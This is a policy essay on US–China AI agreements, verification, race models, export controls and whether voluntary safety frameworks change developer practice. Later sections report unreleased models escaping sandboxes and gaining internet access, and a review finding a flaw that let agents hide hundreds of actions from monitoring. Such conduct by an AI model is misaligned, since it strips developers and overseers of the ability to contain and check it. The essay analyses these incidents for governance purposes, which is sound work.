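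Using more verification methods would raise the chance of detecting a violation if the methods fail for different reasons. Six independent methods that each have a 30% chance of finding a violation would together have an 88% chance. But a small, loyal team in an underground data centre could evade satellites, whistleblowers and interviews at once, so the real chance would be lower.

Governments can begin with agreements that need less verification. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials planned to discuss warnings about safety problems and ways of sharing test methods in November. Neither requires counting chips. For more ambitious agreements, IFP proposes a contest in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another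 team cheated. The contest could show whether the meters, taps and transcripts work when someone is trying to cheat, but with clusters of under 1 megawatt it can't show whether spies would find a secret data centre.

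## Whether the United States and China would keep to an agreement

Inspections can help each government learn what the other is doing, but a government may still break an agreement if it expects to gain from doing so. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a limit on AI would achieve little unless both kept to it. So far they have agreed only to talk, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. These promises are fairly easy to keep because neither country has to slow down its AI companies.

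### When restraint is the better choice

The earlier example of two developers deciding whether to test also applies to two governments deciding whether to restrain their AI companies. In these made-up scores, each government gets 3 if both restrain their companies and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each government therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

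Now suppose that racing could cause a disaster that hurts both countries, such as a model escaping human control. Let D be the expected loss, meaning the chance of the disaster multiplied by the damage. Each country loses D if either of them races, and the loss is the same whether one or both do. If D is 2, the scores become:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3 each | US −2, China 2 |
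| **US races** | US 2, China −2 | −1 each |

Restraint is now better if the other country also restrains, but racing is still better if the other country races. The right choice therefore depends on p, the chance that the other country restrains. The average scores are:

- Restraint: 3p − D(1 − p)
- Racing: 4p + 1(1 − p) − D, which simplifies to 1 + 3p − D

A country always gives up one point by restraining, but it avoids the loss D only if its rival restrains too. If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is at least as good as not restraining when pD ≥ 1, or p ≥ 1/D. With D at 2, each government needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to restrain. If D is below 1, restraint is the worse choice even for a government that is certain its rival will restrain.

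Fear of disaster doesn't guarantee restraint. If each government is certain the other will race, both will race however large D is, because one government stopping on its own wouldn't prevent the disaster. The result also depends on the other scores.

| Change to the example with D = 2 | How likely must the rival be to restrain? |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| The shared loss rises to 5 | 20% |
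| The shared loss falls to 0.8 | No chance is high enough |
| Mutual restraint is worth only 2 to the country that is behind | 100%, for that country |
| Racing alone is worth 10 before the loss | No chance is high enough unless the loss is at least 7 |

The country that is behind might gain less from mutual restraint because a freeze would keep it behind. Chinese commentators already make this complaint about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports the view that three-way talks with Washington and Moscow would be unfair while China's arsenal is so much smaller. A government that believes, as Trump does, that whoever wins at AI wins overall would value being the sole winner so highly that only a very large shared danger would make it hold back.

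### How verification and beliefs about danger change the result

Verification can make restraint more attractive by giving each government more reason to expect the other to comply. If D is 2, for example, Washington races when it thinks Beijing is 40% likely to comply but holds back if inspections raise that estimate to 70%.

Verification can work even when neither government fears a disaster. Suppose D is zero, and each government restrains itself until it catches the other racing, then starts racing too. A government that races in secret gets 4 if nobody notices and 1 if its rival finds out in time. If the chance of discovery is q, its average score is 4 − 3q, which is less than the 3 it gets from restraint when q is above one third. This works only if the rival can find out early and catch up quickly, because a rival that learns of a secret project after it has succeeded can't reduce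 the winner's score to 1.

Disagreement between the two governments about the danger is harder to overcome. If Washington puts D at 4 and Beijing puts it at 0.8, Washington will hold back if it is at least 25% confident that Beijing will too, but Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Once Washington realises this, it will race as well, so the less worried government decides the outcome.

Public statements suggest that neither government is worried enough to stop. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. At a forum in Hong Kong in the week of 30 November, leading Chinese experts rejected calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory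 committee, put development above everything else. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their designed limits or change their own goals.

These experts don't dismiss the danger, however. Gong Ke, who runs an institute on China's AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thinks AI systems have already begun to help improve themselves. They also favoured working with the United States on safety. Their remarks suggest that China would accept common standards more readily than a pause, though we can't infer from them what China's leaders believe in private.

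### How knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The two-state game leaves out how careful each racer is. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and choose how much effort to put into safety. The simplest version with two teams works like this:

1. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and 1.
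2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its final score is its ability minus its safety level.
3. The team with the higher score wins. If its safety level is 0.3, its AI has a 30% chance of being safe and a 70% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

Suppose each team cares only about winning safely and considers a safe victory by its rival as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

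If both teams can see that one has an ability of 0.7 and the other 0.6, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.1 to be sure of winning, which makes a disaster 90% likely. If the leader chose 0.3 instead, its rival could choose 0.19 and win. Across all possible pairs of abilities, the average chance of disaster is 67%, compared with 50% when the teams know nothing.

Knowing each other's abilities makes the danger worse only if the race is close. If the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, which happens in a quarter of races, it can be safer than it would have been without the information. Less hostility also reduces the danger. The leader's safety level, which can't go above 1, equals its lead divided by "enmity", a measure of hostility that runs from 0 to 1. If each team values its rival's safe success half as much as its own, enmity is 0.5, and the average chance of disaster falls to about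 42% when both teams know everything and to zero when they know nothing.

Former American officials say the US–China talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. This is one argument for the talks, but in the model, learning that China is close behind would make American developers less careful. Inspectors could avoid some of this harm by reporting only whether a country had complied, without revealing how good its AI systems were.

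In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) applies similar reasoning to publication. He thinks openness is mostly beneficial in the short and medium term, but that sharing code and scientific findings could later make the race closer, so the leader would have less time to stop and work on safety. He is more positive about openness about safety methods and goals, and he recognises that wide access could prevent a small group from keeping AI's benefits for itself.

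Both arguments depend on assumptions that may be wrong. In the 2016 model there is one winner, safety work always slows a team down, and the teams can't make an agreement, so we can't use it to judge whether sharing information under a well-enforced treaty would be dangerous. Today's AI market has room for several developers, who overtake each other every few months, so coming second is not a disaster for a company or a country. The model would fit better if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because a small lead might then become permanent.

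### Talks between the two governments since 2023

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in California | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to start a new dialogue |
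| 20 September 2026 | Trade negotiators in New York | First session of the dialogue |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An understanding on military AI, according to American officials |

The first attempt achieved little. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that neither side had explained what form the talks would take, and that China's account of the agreement was vaguer than the White House's. At their only meeting, in Geneva, the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions on technology. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) describes the earlier dialogues as failures but argues that models able to find serious software flaws have given both countries a stronger reason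 to talk.

The statement on nuclear weapons was more successful, probably because it was easy to accept. Neither government wanted a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, and neither had to give up a weapon or let anyone inspect its command system. Nobody outside those systems can check whether the two governments are keeping to the statement.

In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol is a sensible place to start because criminals and terrorists threaten both governments, and stopping them doesn't require either country to fall behind. But it is awkward for China, whose companies publish the weights of some of their best models.

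Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the talks in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue and said it was held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including AI in the trade consultations gives the AI talks senior leadership but also exposes them to trade disputes, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

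At the Washington summit a few days later, the presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security at the earlier talks. Under that proposal, each government would still decide whether its own accident was serious enough to report.

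Trump showed little willingness to share. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was at least a year ahead and "I'm not looking to open it up." He also refused to slow American development. The two countries could still exchange incident notices, which need not contain commercial secrets, but his positions would rule out a shared research project and probably any inspection of American data centres.

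Unofficial meetings go into more detail. In Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants discussed how to sort AI risks into levels and what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In Beijing in August 2026, Chinese officials and researchers met American participants from the Asia Society and elsewhere, and AI was again on the agenda (MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026)). These groups can't commit either government, but they can work out definitions that officials could later use in an incident notice.

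### What happened in November 2026

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also described a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents as something the governments were still establishing, six weeks after the Washington summit.

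Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

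China's account says only that the two countries should prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and doesn't mention limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the military understanding. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. China could therefore let an AI system choose individual targets without breaking any promise it has published.

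Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. The statement was still a notable change, because he had told the UN two months earlier that he rejected international control of AI.

The next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On the 24th, Abiri's (2026) Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described it as planned for November and suggested that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December there was no public confirmation that the session had taken place, and no published result. The officials may have met privately or postponed the session. Unless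 one of the governments says more, the session is not evidence that the dialogue is working.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will have to divide their time between AI, tariffs and the trade truce. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any agreement on guardrails is therefore more likely to come from the two presidents than from the whole group.

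### Export controls as leverage and as an obstacle

The United States' main bargaining tool is its control over advanced chips. The United States could offer China more computing power in return for inspections or limits on dangerous training runs, but it hasn't publicly done so, and China may not want the chips enough to accept.

The H200, one of Nvidia's older AI chips, is the most advanced that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. After the May summit, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reported that none had reached China because Beijing was restricting purchases, even though the Commerce Department had licensed some sales. In November, Bessent still described a "paucity of orders". He thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. Even so, China's leaders seem willing to accept worse chips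 now to depend less on Washington later.

China also has leverage because it controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* explains that China suspended export controls on rare earths while the United States eased some controls on chips. So the two countries can trade concessions on export controls, but neither of these concessions required them to make AI safer.

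Chip controls also cause resentment, which makes safety talks harder. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those they rent in overseas data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A *China Daily* editorial had already accused Washington of contradicting itself by proposing cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Xi still met Trump and called for more coordination on AI safety. The controls evidently don't prevent talks, though they may prevent anything that requires more trust.

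In the 2016 race model, the export controls could make a disaster less likely by increasing the American lead, but more likely by raising enmity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they increase the lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the leader's safety level would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, but if the controls also raised enmity to 1, the safety level would fall to 0.3. Anyone who defends export controls on safety grounds needs to consider both effects and explain why the leader would use its extra time for safety.

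Rented computing power might be a better bargaining tool than chip sales, because the United States can't easily take back an H200 after selling it, while the operator of an American-controlled data centre can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models by restricting remote access, but it has also given up a benefit it could have offered and later withdrawn. China would have good reason to distrust such an offer, because the United States suddenly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June.

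### Lessons from a missile treaty and a hotline

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can keep a demanding agreement for years. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, and inspectors could visit relevant sites until 2001. In 2014, however, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

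Both countries had strong reasons to comply at first. The missiles could reach their targets within minutes, which left leaders very little time to decide whether a warning was real. Each side also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so it gave up only a small part of its power. A cap on frontier training would require the United States and China to give up much more, because both governments see advanced AI as central to their economies and armed forces.

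The treaty also became less attractive as other countries built similar missiles. American officials complained that it didn't bind China, which had many missiles in the banned range. An AI agreement between the United States and China could have the same problem if developers elsewhere caught up, though few countries now have enough computing power to do so.

The incident channel is a much smaller commitment, and some people have compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone". That hotline was a teleprinter link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the United States used it to explain that aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help a damaged American ship. Moscow could easily have thought they were joining the war. A quick notice about an AI agent's break-in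 might prevent a similar misunderstanding.

The military hotline between Washington and Beijing has been less reliable. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In November 2023 the governments agreed to restore the hotline, but they have used it little since. China has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, which is when both countries need them most.

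A new military working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 but has not announced any specific agreements. During the Cold War, American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. The United States and China could test the AI channel by exchanging a practice incident notice every week, so that each would know who receives the message and how long a reply takes. If one side stopped answering during a trade dispute, the other would at least find out before a real emergency.

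## Whether voluntary commitments change what developers do

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has promised to slow its AI companies, so most promises to test models or hold back a release have come from the companies themselves. A company can publish a safety plan without changing how it works, and even a change in how it works may not make its models less dangerous. Researchers have measured fairly well whether companies publish these plans, but they have poor measurements of working practices and almost none of the effect on risk.

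### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting unreleased weights, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and answered them from what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

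The average score was 53%; OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores they describe.

A company that guards its model weights well but says nothing about it would also score zero. Conversely, 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

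The study also has no earlier scores for comparison. Every company had reported what its models could do, for example, but companies advertise that anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The group may help its members keep their promises, or companies that already take safety seriously may be more likely to join. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

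### Frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to assess because they came with a deadline. Companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for controlling severe risks, by the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days around the deadline, which is good evidence that the commitment led some companies to publish.

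Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul summit commitments, four more than at the summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are probably IBM and Samsung, which signed at the summit but appear on neither of that study's lists.

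A count of published frameworks doesn't show how detailed they are, so Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately demanding, but a framework combining the best practices from all 12 would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write the third-highest-scoring framework. They published their reasons for every score, so others can check for bias.

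A high score doesn't mean that a company follows its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual public account of a model's tests, although it had committed to sharing its results. Grok 4 exceeded the hacking thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, which it published the following month.

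### The Hiroshima reports

Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report how they follow the voluntary code of conduct of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and the OECD publishes their reports. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* records 19 reports by April 2025, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* records 25 by 4 May 2026, so only about six organisations joined in a year.

The OECD launched a simpler version on 28 May 2026, with different questions for organisations that build models, build applications or use them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not on the launch list, though they can report without pledging. The number of participants is therefore a poor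 measure of how much frontier development the scheme covers.

*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that participants found reporting helped them build skills and coordinate internally. That would be a change in practice, but the evidence is self-reported. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, has the same weakness because it relies on self-reports from 20 organisations.

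To learn whether a voluntary practice reduces risk, researchers would need to compare failures at companies that follow it with failures at companies that don't. Existing incident reports are too patchy for that comparison.

### Weaker promises

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original September 2023 framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The company dropped this pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review.

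An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised its safety policy three more times.

Stelling and colleagues had given their highest score to the version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February. They credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when they weakened their own frameworks in 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several promises. Google DeepMind allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk compared with competitors' models. If companies measure themselves against each other this way, one company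 that lowers its standards makes it easier for the others to lower theirs.

The retreat seems fairly widespread. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

### Why companies paused anyway

Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. Most of what they stopped was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success.

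| Company | What it paused | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, and external hacking tests | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |

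*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The September pause came after another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's own count of 11 days, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

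Commitments explain some of this restraint. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" capability level, and had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. The company might not have stopped at that point without a framework that defined the level in advance. But Anthropic paused training six months after deleting its pledge to do so, and OpenAI paused in September after an escape, not after a model crossed a threshold.

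Public exposure probably mattered in August, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems a month earlier. It is a weaker explanation for the September pause, which seems to have begun on the day of the incident, several days before OpenAI reported it publicly. The company may still have expected the news to come out.

Self-interest best explains the pauses. An agent that escapes can damage its developer's systems, upset customers and lead to lawsuits, so the developer has reason to stop it even without a commitment. Self-interest also explains why the pauses were short, since losing two weeks does a company much less harm than falling several months behind. Better evidence that commitments matter would be a company stopping at a threshold it had set in advance, without any incident, for long enough to lose ground to competitors. None of the pauses in the table clearly meets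 that description.

The September pause may still have reduced risk. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company says it fixed these flaws before resuming training. In a separate review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

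### Preparing to respond together

A company can keep all its promises and still be badly prepared for an accident that involves other organisations. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company frameworks focus on preventing harm and include too little planning for a joint response when prevention fails. Even if safeguards stop 99% of dangerous failures, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 independent failures gets through.

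Many frameworks state what a developer will do when its model crosses a threshold, but the developer doesn't know how others will react. Suppose a model copies itself onto rented servers. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut the servers down at once, while the cloud company plans to keep them running until investigators have saved the evidence. Each plan is reasonable, but the two companies would discover the conflict during the emergency.

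Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in this kind of preparation because, like safety research, it is a public good. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments based on climate change, players contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know exactly where the danger point was, even though they would all have preferred to cooperate.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority:

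1. An independent panel chooses scenarios, such as a cyberattack that also disables safety systems in a biology laboratory.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans for each scenario. They state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and points out gaps and conflicts.
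4. Participants practise their responses, and the panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

Companies with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing power. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha recognises that companies might file impressive plans they can't carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios. Some participants might treat a filed plan as enough preparation.

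A public authority would probably need legal powers to make companies post bonds, so the strongest version of the registry would not be purely voluntary. A basic version would need only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha thinks a worldwide scheme is unrealistic for now, but countries could start separately and use compatible procedures. Regular exercises might have helped OpenAI trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents sooner.

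### Do voluntary promises lead to laws or replace them?

According to GovAI, company frameworks have served as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. The EU's code of practice is one, optional way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

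California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it can cost to develop a leading model. New York's RAISE Act will separately require developers to report safety incidents.

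A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company that says it "may" invite outside testers can hardly break that promise. xAI made its wording vaguer in August 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53, so the law didn't create this problem, but could make it worse. The European approach is less vulnerable to vague promises because the code sets criteria for what a framework must contain.

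Critics worry that voluntary commitments reduce the pressure for legislation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action. The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. Three years later, the federal government chose another voluntary text, the White House Accord.

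California's experience gives both sides some support. In September 2024 the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies much more on plans that companies write themselves. The existing frameworks probably made a law easier to pass, but they gave legislators a weaker model to copy. The EU adopted its AI Act while companies were making voluntary promises, so they don't always prevent stricter rules.

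The White House Accord will soon provide another test. On 3 December the White House said the accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor with access to internal records could check much better than researchers reading published documents whether companies have changed their practices, but the public would benefit only if the companies released the findings. A company will not break the law by missing these dates, but California can still fine a large developer that violates its own framework.
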